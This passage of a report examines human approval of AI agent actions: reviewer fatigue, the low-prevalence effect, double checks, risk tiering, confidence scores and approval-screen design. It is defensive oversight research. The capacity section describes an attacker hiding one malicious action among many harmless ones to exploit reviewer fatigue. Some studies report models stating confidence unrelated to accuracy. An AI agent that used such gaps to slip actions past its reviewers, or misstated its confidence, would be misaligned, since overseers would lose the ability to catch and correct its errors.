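The label explains only a small part of the remaining error. Under either label, about half of the 3-point error remained, even though the correct answers were on the screen. Teachers seem to have started from the existing mark and moved only part of the way to the correct one. They also left larger errors when the mark was too high (1.8 to 1.9 points under both labels) than when it was too low. A mark that is too low resembles a refund agent's wrong refusal. The experiment suggests that reviewers may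 be worse at correcting an AI's wrong refusal than a colleague's, but it gives no reason to think that they miss wrong refusals more than wrong payments. Each teacher also judged only one fictional exercise, with no real student affected.

Hiring experiments have produced different results on how strongly people follow AI recommendations. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias when they chose candidates without AI, but they followed severely biased recommendations from a simulated AI system about 90% of the time.

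The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that AI advice had much less influence on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality among its inputs and favored men and Germans, while a "fair" model left both out. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with advice from one of the models. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

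The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair model and the generic, discriminatory one. Neither model had much influence on a single choice. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But a small influence in the same direction over many choices changed the overall result. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favored women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favored men. Neither the warning nor the freedom to override the advice prevented these shifts.

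Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice even when it is good, and not automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either model every time. They were paid for picking applicants who performed well and not for being fair, which makes it harder to count decisions to follow the discriminatory model as missed errors. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for feedback on past decisions and guidance on when to override a recommendation. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

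The detection rate doesn't capture aversion, since a reviewer who rejects every proposal has a detection rate of 100%. A company also needs to know how many good proposals its reviewers reject, such as a refund agent's proposal to repay a customer who deserved the money.

### Which errors people find

How often reviewers catch an error depends heavily on how hard it is to recognize. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025; final version in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, April 2026), Beck, Eckman and colleagues showed 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether each figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, and four of the last seven were wrong.

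The workers caught 82% of the figures with a simple slip, such as two confused digits. They caught about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that took knowledge of the accounting rules to spot, although the rules were shown on every screen. One figure was correct, but only 21% of the workers accepted it. Recognizing that it was correct required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

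A refund that exceeds the order total resembles the confused digits, and software can catch it with a fixed rule, without a person. Deciding whether a damage report justifies an exception to the returns policy requires interpreting rules. Companies send this type of case to people, but it is the type these workers handled worst. Professional reviewers who know the policy should do better than online workers after a short tutorial. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so the 31% may reflect the difficulty of the rules more than deference to the AI.

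In the same experiment, half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They let more errors through than the other workers did, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A company creates a similar imbalance if its reviewers can approve a refund with one click but have to write a justification to refuse it.

A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference, though it was only £0.75 and went to the top 10%. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong also made no difference, which is mild evidence against the idea that a few early successes lead people to trust a system too much. The workers' attitudes mattered more. Fewer than half had taken a survey a week earlier, but among those who had, workers who were skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who liked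 AI missed more. An employer can't easily choose reviewers by their opinions, but it can warn them that the AI could be wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93% of participants who had received such a warning later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others, though both groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong.

In most of these experiments, errors were far more common than they would be in a working system. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes earlier research on the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching images are more likely to miss a target if targets are rare. Breast cancer screening, for example, finds only three to five cancers per 1,000 cases. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the last seven figures were wrong, whereas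 Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. The low-prevalence effect may partly explain why the testers did so much worse, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

Airports deal with this problem by adding fake weapons to some X-ray images, so that screeners find something often enough to keep looking. A company could do the same with invented refund requests, as long as its system cannot pay them. The company would also learn how often its reviewers catch them.

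The best evidence in favor of reviewers comes from child welfare. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied call workers who decide which reports about children to investigate. A computer model gave each case a risk score, but errors in the input data made some scores wrong. The researchers compared the scores the workers saw with the ones they should have seen. The workers were more likely to override a score when it was badly wrong. They also investigated about 30% of the cases with the lowest scores. They were less consistent when the model overstated the risk, and clearly corrected it only in the highest band of scores. These were real decisions in a working office, and the workers did not know that anyone would later study the faulty scores.

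The call workers had information about the case that didn't come from the model. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they could look up a family's correct history in the underlying records. They had also heard the call, which was not an input to the model.

*Putting a Human in the Loop*, an Oxford Law Blogs post by Sele and Chugunova, describes an experiment in which people lacked such information. In it, 292 students at ETH, a technical university, predicted how strangers had done in a math test, using only a short profile of each person and a recommendation from either a statistical model or other people. They were less likely to adjust a recommendation with a large error than one with a small error, and their adjustments made the predictions less accurate on average. Unlike the call workers, who corrected the worst scores most, the students had no other source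 of information and so no good way to tell which recommendations were badly wrong.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists also improved when they received contextual information that the AI lacked, but did no better on average when they received the AI's predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence, although the two were not independent. The paper concludes that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case either to a person or to the AI than to a person with the AI's help.

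This fits a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. These averages don't settle whether a company should have approval steps. A reviewer who can only approve or refuse isn't trying to improve every decision, and a company may accept slightly lower overall accuracy to stop a few very damaging mistakes. But the reviewer must be good at recognizing those mistakes, and the pattern suggests that this is most likely where the reviewer has information that the agent lacks.

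Even when people have the right information, they don't always use it. In two experiments, physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted by how strongly they would respond to a drug. The physicians saw how each patient fared, which gave them enough information to detect the error, but they didn't detect it. DHInsights, a trade publication, reports that they did no better than members of the public in an earlier study. These physicians had to notice a pattern across many patients, whereas a call worker could look up one family's record. But the Greek teachers also had all the information they needed, and they corrected only about half of the error. The call workers were deciding about real children and the teachers about an invented exercise, which may explain some of the difference, but no study here tested that directly.

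### Several reviewers for the highest tier

In theory, AWS's option of requiring several reviewers should catch more wrong decisions. Cymek gives the example of an inspector who finds 70% of faults. A second inspector who is just as good and works independently would find 70% of the 30% that the first missed, bringing the total to 91%. A third would bring it to 97.3%.

The calculation assumes that a single objection is enough to stop the action. The result also depends heavily on how good each reviewer is. If each one caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, two independent reviewers would catch about 25%, and matching the classifier's 89% would take about 15.

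Real reviewers are also seldom independent. In Cymek (2018), *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, participants cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. When partners expected only their team to be evaluated, each made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone, and together they did no better than one person. Psychologists call this social loafing, putting less effort into a shared task than into one's own. The effect disappeared when participants expected feedback on their individual performance, and pairs then found more failures than people who worked alone.

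Hospitals have relied on double checks for decades, but the second check easily becomes a formality. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses. In 92.5% of those cases, the second nurse took part, but the first nurse shared information that could influence the result. Only 36 doses, or 1%, received an independent check.

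For the doses that required a double check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between checking and fewer errors. Nurses skipped or failed to complete the check for only 231 of these doses, so the comparison group was small and the margin of error is too wide to rule out a worthwhile benefit. There were only 36 independent checks, too few to judge their effect. When a double check was optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower if nurses chose to do one. Nurses who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful in general, so the check itself may not account for all of the difference.

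Other research on nursing is just as inconclusive. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checking and 2.98 with single checking, though that study's authors questioned whether the difference was clinically important. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026), a systematic review, points out that a record of a completed double check doesn't establish that the second nurse checked independently. Likewise, two approvals in a company's records don't establish that the second reviewer examined the case, because that reviewer may have seen the first approval and simply added another.

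Two reviewers can catch more than one under favorable conditions. In two laboratory experiments, Cymek had people search simulated mammograms for rare targets, either alone or as the first or second of two inspectors. In the experiment where the second inspector could see the first's marks, single inspectors found about 36% of the targets in the final block of images and pairs found 67%. Pairs also raised more false alarms. The second inspectors spent less time on each image than the first but still found targets that the first had missed.

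The evidence for hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second is fairly weak. In Cymek's other experiment, where the second inspector couldn't see the first's marks, pairs found 70% of the targets, almost the same share as when the marks were visible. She also cites a study of real mammograms in which hiding the first radiologist's result led to slightly more detected cancers and slightly more false alarms. But in earlier experiments, inspectors who had other tasks to do at the same time checked considerably less when they could see a reliable partner's ratings. Those pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

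A manager who approves refunds between meetings is in a similar position to the inspectors who had other tasks. There is a good case for hiding the first decision from such reviewers and giving each of them feedback on the errors they missed. Both measures take little time compared with the second review itself. At the children's hospital, each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

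## Does reviewing only the risky cases catch more errors?

Reviewing only the risky cases can catch more errors if the system sends most of the dangerous actions to reviewers and reviewers do better with fewer requests. AWS writes that risk tiers "focus reviewer attention on the decisions where human judgment matters most", but gives no figures for either condition. Both conditions depend partly on the classifier, the fixed rule or model that assigns each action to a tier.

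### The arithmetic of tiering

Under tiering, a reviewer can stop a dangerous action only if the classifier sends it to review. So:

share caught = share of dangerous actions sent to review × detection rate at that workload

The share of errors caught equals the share of errors sent to review multiplied by the reviewers' detection rate. If reviewers check every action, the share caught is their detection rate under a full workload. Tiering, which sends only the risky cases to review, catches more errors if the share of errors it sends is larger than the full-workload detection rate divided by the light-workload rate.

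The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If reviewers who see every action are tired for most of the day, reviewing only flagged actions at the 17% rate catches just as many dangerous ones when the classifier flags 29% (5/17) of them. If their sessions are short, the testers' overall rate of 13.6% is a fairer comparison, and the classifier has to flag 80%.

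| Share of dangerous actions sent to review | Share that fresh reviewers catch | Compared with tired reviewers who see everything (5%) | Compared with the testers' overall rate (13.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | Better | Better |
| 80% | 13.6% | Better | Equal |
| 50% | 8.5% | Better | Worse |
| 29% | 4.9% | About equal | Worse |
| 20% | 3.4% | Worse | Worse |

Even with a perfect classifier, the share of dangerous commands caught can't exceed the fresh reviewers' detection rate. With these testers, 83 of every 100 dangerous commands would still get through. Once the classifier is fairly good, a company gains more by helping its reviewers detect danger. If the classifier sends 80% of dangerous commands to review, raising that to 100% would add 3.4 percentage points to the share caught, whereas doubling the fresh reviewers' detection rate would add 13.6.

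If a classifier recognizes danger much better than people do, using it only to choose which cases they review also wastes its accuracy. If Anthropic's classifier had only passed the commands it flagged to the same testers, the testers would have stopped 13% of all the dangerous commands, compared with 89% when the classifier blocks them itself. Claude Code's auto mode therefore lets the classifier block a command before a person reviews it. The agent then looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool returns to manual approval. Blocking first works well for shell commands, since a wrongly blocked command usually has a substitute, but less well for refund exceptions, since a customer whose refund is wrongly blocked has no other way to get the money.

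A company also can't easily learn what share of dangerous actions its classifier sends to review, because nobody checks the actions that skip it. AWS advises teams to check their workflow metrics periodically for signs of reviewer fatigue and adjust the tier thresholds. But raising a threshold may let more dangerous actions run without review even as it reduces fatigue, and the workflow metrics would show only the drop in fatigue. To measure how many dangerous actions were missed, a team would have to examine a random sample of the actions that ran without approval.

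### When errors are rare

A reviewer's detection rate depends on how common errors are as well as how many requests arrive. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment on the low-prevalence effect, in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

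Tiering makes errors more common in the reviewer's queue. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the classifier sends 100 actions to review, including 8 of the dangerous ones. The share of dangerous actions in the queue rises from 1% to 8%. Anthropic's testers each encountered only one dangerous command per session, so the 17% may understate the share they would have caught in a queue of mostly suspicious commands.

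Along with this gain, reviewers would reject more good proposals. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They separated sensitivity (how well a person can tell targets from everything else) from the decision criterion (how much evidence the person requires before reporting a target). When targets were rare, people required much more evidence, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), but their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Reviewers whose queue held a higher share of bad proposals would therefore reject more proposals, both bad and good, without getting better at telling them apart. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies found larger shifts than big ones, which is a sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues could also analyze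 fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that qualified.

Reviewers may also miss errors because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of their 60 participants' misses to this. That would be another reason to give reviewers a short queue with more real problems in it.

Feedback can make the effect worse. The shift was larger in studies that told people after every image whether they had been right, probably because nearly every message confirmed that there was nothing to find. A company that told its reviewers after each approval that the refund had been fine might make them less watchful. Researchers have had little success with other remedies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having people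 search in pairs and making them answer more slowly. People found more of the rare targets only when short bursts of frequent targets with feedback were placed among longer stretches without feedback, and the bursts also raised false alarms. For a company that plants invented refund requests to test its reviewers, this suggests grouping some of the requests together and giving feedback on those groups.

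Judging a refund differs from searching an image, and the difference could reverse the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items that varied gradually from one category to another. When one category became rare and people got no feedback, they widened it to include items they had previously left out. A reviewer who seldom sees fraud and never learns how cases turned out might likewise start to reject requests that are only slightly odd.

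### Ignored alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have used a form of tiered review for years. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the prescribing software shows an alert, which the doctor can accept or override. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of the system's 38,409 "very severe" alerts between 2019 and 2021. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020.

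Many of these overrides were probably correct, even though the figures look like rubber-stamping. At the Saudi hospital, the two most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). Both amount to following the advice while dismissing the alert. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides at the teaching hospital recommended something in only 3.2% of cases. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified medical action before the patient's next regular visit, but the doctor had not acted in any of those cases. An override rate, like an approval rate, therefore doesn't show how many of the real problems people caught.

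The teaching hospital also shows how a top tier can fill up with harmless cases. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused 49.8% of the very severe alerts. The software checked for interactions over too long a period and didn't account for facts about the patient, such as heart measurements. With rules this loose, the "very severe" label did little to focus attention. A company with overloaded reviewers should find out which rule generates the most requests, because correcting it might remove a large part of the queue.

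Some direct evidence supports tiers. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* summarizes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues of two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital where the system sorted alerts by severity, and 34% at the hospital where it didn't. With only two hospitals, other differences between them could explain part of the gap. The 100% figure could also mean that the software didn't allow clinicians to refuse those alerts.

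Specialists also favor tiers, but they haven't agreed on how many to use or how to define them, according to *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*. One difficulty is that the companies that supply the severity ratings know the drugs but not the patient. A fixed rule based on the type of action has the same problem, because it can identify a refund but not the circumstances that make a particular refund a mistake.

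### A randomized trial of tiered review

The strongest evidence on tiering comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to a tiered system. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that the tiered system used AI to score each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more.

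*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tiered system found more cancers than standard screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, without a significant rise in the false-positive rate. The tiered system also needed 44.2% fewer readings (61,248 compared with 109,692).

Finding more cancers at screening is useful mainly if fewer dangerous ones appear later. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with tiering and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers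 had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, and the result is within that limit. In *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Lund University announced the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers against 93, but a difference that small could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that the program cut readings by nearly half without an unacceptable rise in interval cancers.

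The AI ranked the scans very well. In an earlier analysis of about 80,000 of the women, half of whom had tiered screening, the top tier held 7% of the scans and 208 of the 244 cancers found. Among the 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or about one per 5,000 readings. These figures leave out cancers that everyone missed, so they don't show what share of all cancers the AI placed in the top tier. In earlier studies of the same AI version, only 45% of interval cancers were in the top tier.

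Lång and colleagues also used the low-prevalence effect. They expected radiologists to need less evidence to recall a woman if they knew her scan was high-risk, and more if they knew it was low-risk. The results fit that expectation, but the trial couldn't separate this effect from the help radiologists got from the AI's marks. It also doesn't show that a lighter workload kept radiologists fresher, because the same radiologists read scans from both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read.

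Every woman in MASAI had at least one human reader, so the trial compared one reviewer with two, whereas AWS's autonomous tier has none. A Spanish trial of 31,301 women, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), comes closer to testing that tier. In its AI strategy, no radiologist read the scans the AI rated low-risk, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The researchers also had every scan read in the standard way, which let them compare the two strategies on the same women. The AI strategy cut the workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But it also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set. In a business, the equivalent would be catching more bad refunds but delaying more good ones.

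Both trials support tiering as a method, but a company can't assume it would get similar results. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out that MASAI tested one AI system in one country, with moderately to highly experienced readers. The developers of that system had more than 200,000 scans to train and test it on, with the marked cancers confirmed by biopsy, while a company may have only a few hundred refunds that it knows were wrong. Missed cancers usually become apparent within a few years, but a company may never find out that it paid a fraudulent claim. Fraudsters would also change their claims to get a low risk score, which tumors don't do.

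### Can the agent's confidence pick the cases?

Microsoft's training module uses the agent's own confidence as one signal for review. For this to work, the score has to be lower when the agent is wrong. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, is a related but different property. An agent that is right 88% of the time and reports 0.88 for every proposal is perfectly calibrated, but reviewers can't use its scores to choose cases because they are all the same. Adjusting scores to match past accuracy, as Microsoft advises, improves calibration, but it can't separate good proposals from bad ones when their scores are identical.

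The Brier score rewards both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875 on average.

Models vary widely on this measure. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some designed to be unknowable. The best two scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five did worse than honest guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Newer models weren't always better. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, which matters to companies that run agents on small models to save money.

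Multiple-choice questions are very different from agents' usual work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested leading models from six companies on a task closer to that work. Each model searched a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The models were right 83–89% of the time when the folder held only the relevant documents, and 68–81% of the time when it also held irrelevant ones. They stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Sánchez cautions that several of the study's conclusions depend on the grading method.

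A review threshold helps little with scores like these. Wherever a company sets it, wrong answers are about as likely as right ones to pass without review.

Two other studies found similar problems on more unusual tasks. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify an author's age from the writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong, so sending low-confidence answers to a person would have misdirected the reviewers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It predicted an average success rate of 61.7% but achieved 10.3%. This setup exaggerates overconfidence to some extent, because a model that picks problems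 by its own confidence will tend to pick ones where that confidence is too high.

A company can test its own agent by having people carefully check a random sample of proposals from each confidence band. If the high band contains nearly as many errors as the low one, the company shouldn't base any decisions on the score. Until the company has run this test, it makes sense to add cases to the review queue because of low confidence, but never to remove a case because of high confidence if its amount or type of action would otherwise require review.

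### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing everything that might be wrong would be too expensive, so a company needs a way to compare the cost of a review with its benefit. A review pays for itself when

p × L × d > c

where p is the probability that the proposal is wrong, L is the loss if it goes ahead, d is the detection rate and c is the cost of the review. The left side is the loss that the reviewer can be expected to prevent.

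Suppose a review takes four minutes of an employee's time at 45 dollars an hour, so c is 3 dollars. Suppose also that 9% of proposed refunds are wrong and that a wrong refund loses the full amount. Microsoft's 350-dollar example has a confidence of 0.91, which implies the same 9% error rate if it is well calibrated. The table shows the expected saving from reviewing a small refund and a large one. The 50% detection rate is an assumption, and the other two come from Anthropic's testers.

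| Refund | d = 50% | d = 13.6% | d = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.90 | $0.24 | $0.09 |
| $350 | $15.75 | $4.28 | $1.58 |

The small refund isn't worth reviewing at any of these detection rates. The large one is worth reviewing at 50% and barely worth it at 13.6%, but at 5% the company would spend 3 dollars to save 1.58. The smallest refund worth reviewing rises from about 67 dollars at a detection rate of 50% to about 667 dollars at 5%. A company therefore can't choose a sensible dollar limit without a rough idea of what share of wrong refunds its reviewers catch. With these costs, a limit of 200 dollars like the one at Adventure Works is justified only if reviewers catch at least 17% of wrong refunds.

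Reviewers also refuse some good proposals, which adds to the cost of review. If they wrongly refuse 5% of good refunds and each refusal costs 50 dollars in lost business, the average cost of a review rises by 2.28 dollars to 5.28 dollars. At a detection rate of 13.6%, reviewing the 350-dollar refund then no longer saves money.

The result changes when the possible loss is very large. If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly deleting a database worth $1 million, a reviewer who catches only 5% of such errors saves an average of $50 per $3 review. This supports Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to production systems. If an automated check also runs, however, d should include only the errors that the check would have missed.

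### A model of reviewer capacity

The cost rule treats each review as separate, but every request also uses up some of the attention available for the next. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) includes this effect in a simulation of how a reviewer might behave, with no human participants. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches that minimum at the 65th request.

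Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, each of which he had labeled himself as safe, needing approval, or to be blocked. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. He varied the threshold to find what share of actions should go to review to let the fewest dangerous ones through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when everything goes to review |
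|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, the system is safest when some actions skip review. Turan says this result follows from the reviewer fatigue he assumed. It also depends on the risk scores being informative. If the system chose actions for review at random, reviewing fewer of them could only let more dangerous actions through, because even the exhausted reviewer in the model catches one in five.

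The percentages aren't targets for a real company, because Turan chose mostly difficult cases. By his labels, 83 of the 125 actions (66%) were dangerous. A company whose agent seldom does anything dangerous would want to review a far smaller share. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which is far too generous given that Anthropic's testers managed 17% early on. The assumed decline is more realistic, since the model's reviewer ends at a fifth of the starting rate and the testers fell to a little under a third of theirs.

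The labels are another weak point, as they would be for any real classifier. Turan had a language model label the same actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The three agreed only moderately. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but a company has to decide what counts as dangerous before it can measure how many dangerous actions its classifier sends to review.

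In the same model, an attacker can exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a policy that sends 88% of routine actions to review, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a policy that sends 26%, the attack doesn't succeed until after about 100 harmless actions. After about 250, it succeeds roughly 80% of the time under both policies. A more selective classifier only delays the attack, so a company would also need to limit how many requests one agent or customer can send to the same reviewer.

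## What should the reviewer be shown?

The decision context is the information a reviewer receives along with the proposed action. On both of its pages about approval, AWS asks for the proposed action, the agent's reasoning and the likely consequences. The security page adds the data sources behind the proposal, and the reliability page adds the execution history, a record of what the agent has already done on the task. For the 249.99-dollar refund at Adventure Works, the five items might read:

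- **Proposed action:** issue a return label and refund 249.99 dollars on order 45123.
- **Reasoning:** the customer has gold status and seven years of history, and the product arrived damaged.
- **Data sources:** the order database, the customer's profile and version 5 of the returns policy.
- **Consequences:** the company pays out 249.99 dollars, which it can try to recover within 30 days.
- **Execution history:** the lookups the agent made, in order, and any that failed.

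AWS considers it a mistake to show reviewers only the proposed action, because this turns review into "a formality". It doesn't rank the other items. The experimental evidence is fairly good for showing the history and the instructions the agent was supposed to follow, but much weaker for showing the agent's reasoning.

Microsoft is less specific about what goes on the approval card. In its training module, it describes the cards reviewers see in Teams as having "comprehensive context". The module's sample audit record is more detailed, with fields for the request, the data sources, the agent's reasoning, its confidence, the business impact and the reason the case went to a person. A company could build a card from these fields, but the sample values wouldn't give a reviewer enough information. The business impact is listed as "moderate", which doesn't tell the reviewer what will happen.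 The agent's reasoning relies on a support ticket about damage, but the three data sources in the record don't include a ticket system. Unless the ticket is stored in one of those three, the reviewer can't trace the most important claim in the case.

Microsoft's module also describes a mistake that a better card might have prevented. Late one evening, a tired reviewer approves a return exception without noticing that the customer has already received a refund through another channel, and the company pays twice. AWS's execution history might not show this, because it covers what the agent did and another system made the first payment. The card would need to list all earlier refunds on the order. Better still, a fixed rule could check for them before the request reaches a reviewer.

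### Delivering the context

An agent can produce far more text than a reviewer will read, including prompts, retrieved documents, tool results and the model's replies. AWS points out that this is too much for a notification, and that reviewers may not have an account in the agent's application. It recommends the following order:

1. The system writes the full context to durable storage, such as Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service.
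2. Only then does it notify the reviewer.
3. The reviewer reads the context in the same authenticated application in which they approve or refuse.

If reviewers answer by email instead, AWS suggests a presigned link, which gives temporary access to one stored document without a login. Such links should expire quickly, since anyone who has one can open the document. But the reviewer at Adventure Works took 103 minutes to respond, and a link that expired after 15 minutes would have stopped working by then. The application could create a new link whenever the reviewer asks for one.

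AWS also recommends arranging the context to highlight the key decision factors, so that reviewers don't have to read raw logs. It doesn't say what should choose those factors. If the agent's own model writes the highlights, it can leave out the fact that would have led the reviewer to refuse. A company can make sure the facts it knows will matter are included by having ordinary code copy them from its databases onto every card. For a refund, these might be the amount, the days since delivery and any earlier refunds.

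The action shown to the reviewer also has to be the one that runs. In Microsoft's *Building an operations assistant on Azure that waits for approval* (2026), the assistant proposes an incident report and the server stores the proposal. After the user sees a preview and confirms it, the server executes the stored version. The server ignores any version the browser sends back, because someone could have altered it after the preview appeared.

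### What the approval tools supply

The confirmation feature in Amazon Bedrock Agents gives the application much less information than AWS recommends showing reviewers. It sends a function's name and input values. The fields listed in AWS's technical reference page *FunctionInvocationInput* include the function, its parameters and identifiers for the agent, but none covers the agent's reasons or the likely consequences. A developer who showed reviewers only these fields would be making the kind of request AWS warns against, one that describes only the action.

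AWS says the application is responsible for the approval screen, so the feature doesn't contradict the advice, but the developer has to supply the rest of the context. Some of it may be available from the same service. The sample response in AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* includes a section for a trace, a record of the agent's steps, which the application can request. The likely consequences and the customer's earlier refunds would probably have to come from the company's own systems.

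Microsoft's and Google's developer tools leave a similar gap:

| Tool | What it supplies for the approval screen |
|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | Function name and parameter values, with a trace as an option |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Function name and arguments |
| Google's Agent Development Kit | A yes-or-no question, or a message and reply format that the developer writes |
| Azure SRE Agent | What the agent found, the action it proposes and the expected disruption |

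Some of the sample code shows the reviewer less than the tool makes available. In Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, the first C# example prints the name of the function awaiting approval but not its arguments, while the Python version prints both. Omitting the arguments hardly matters for a weather lookup, but a reviewer asked to approve a refund would not see the amount.

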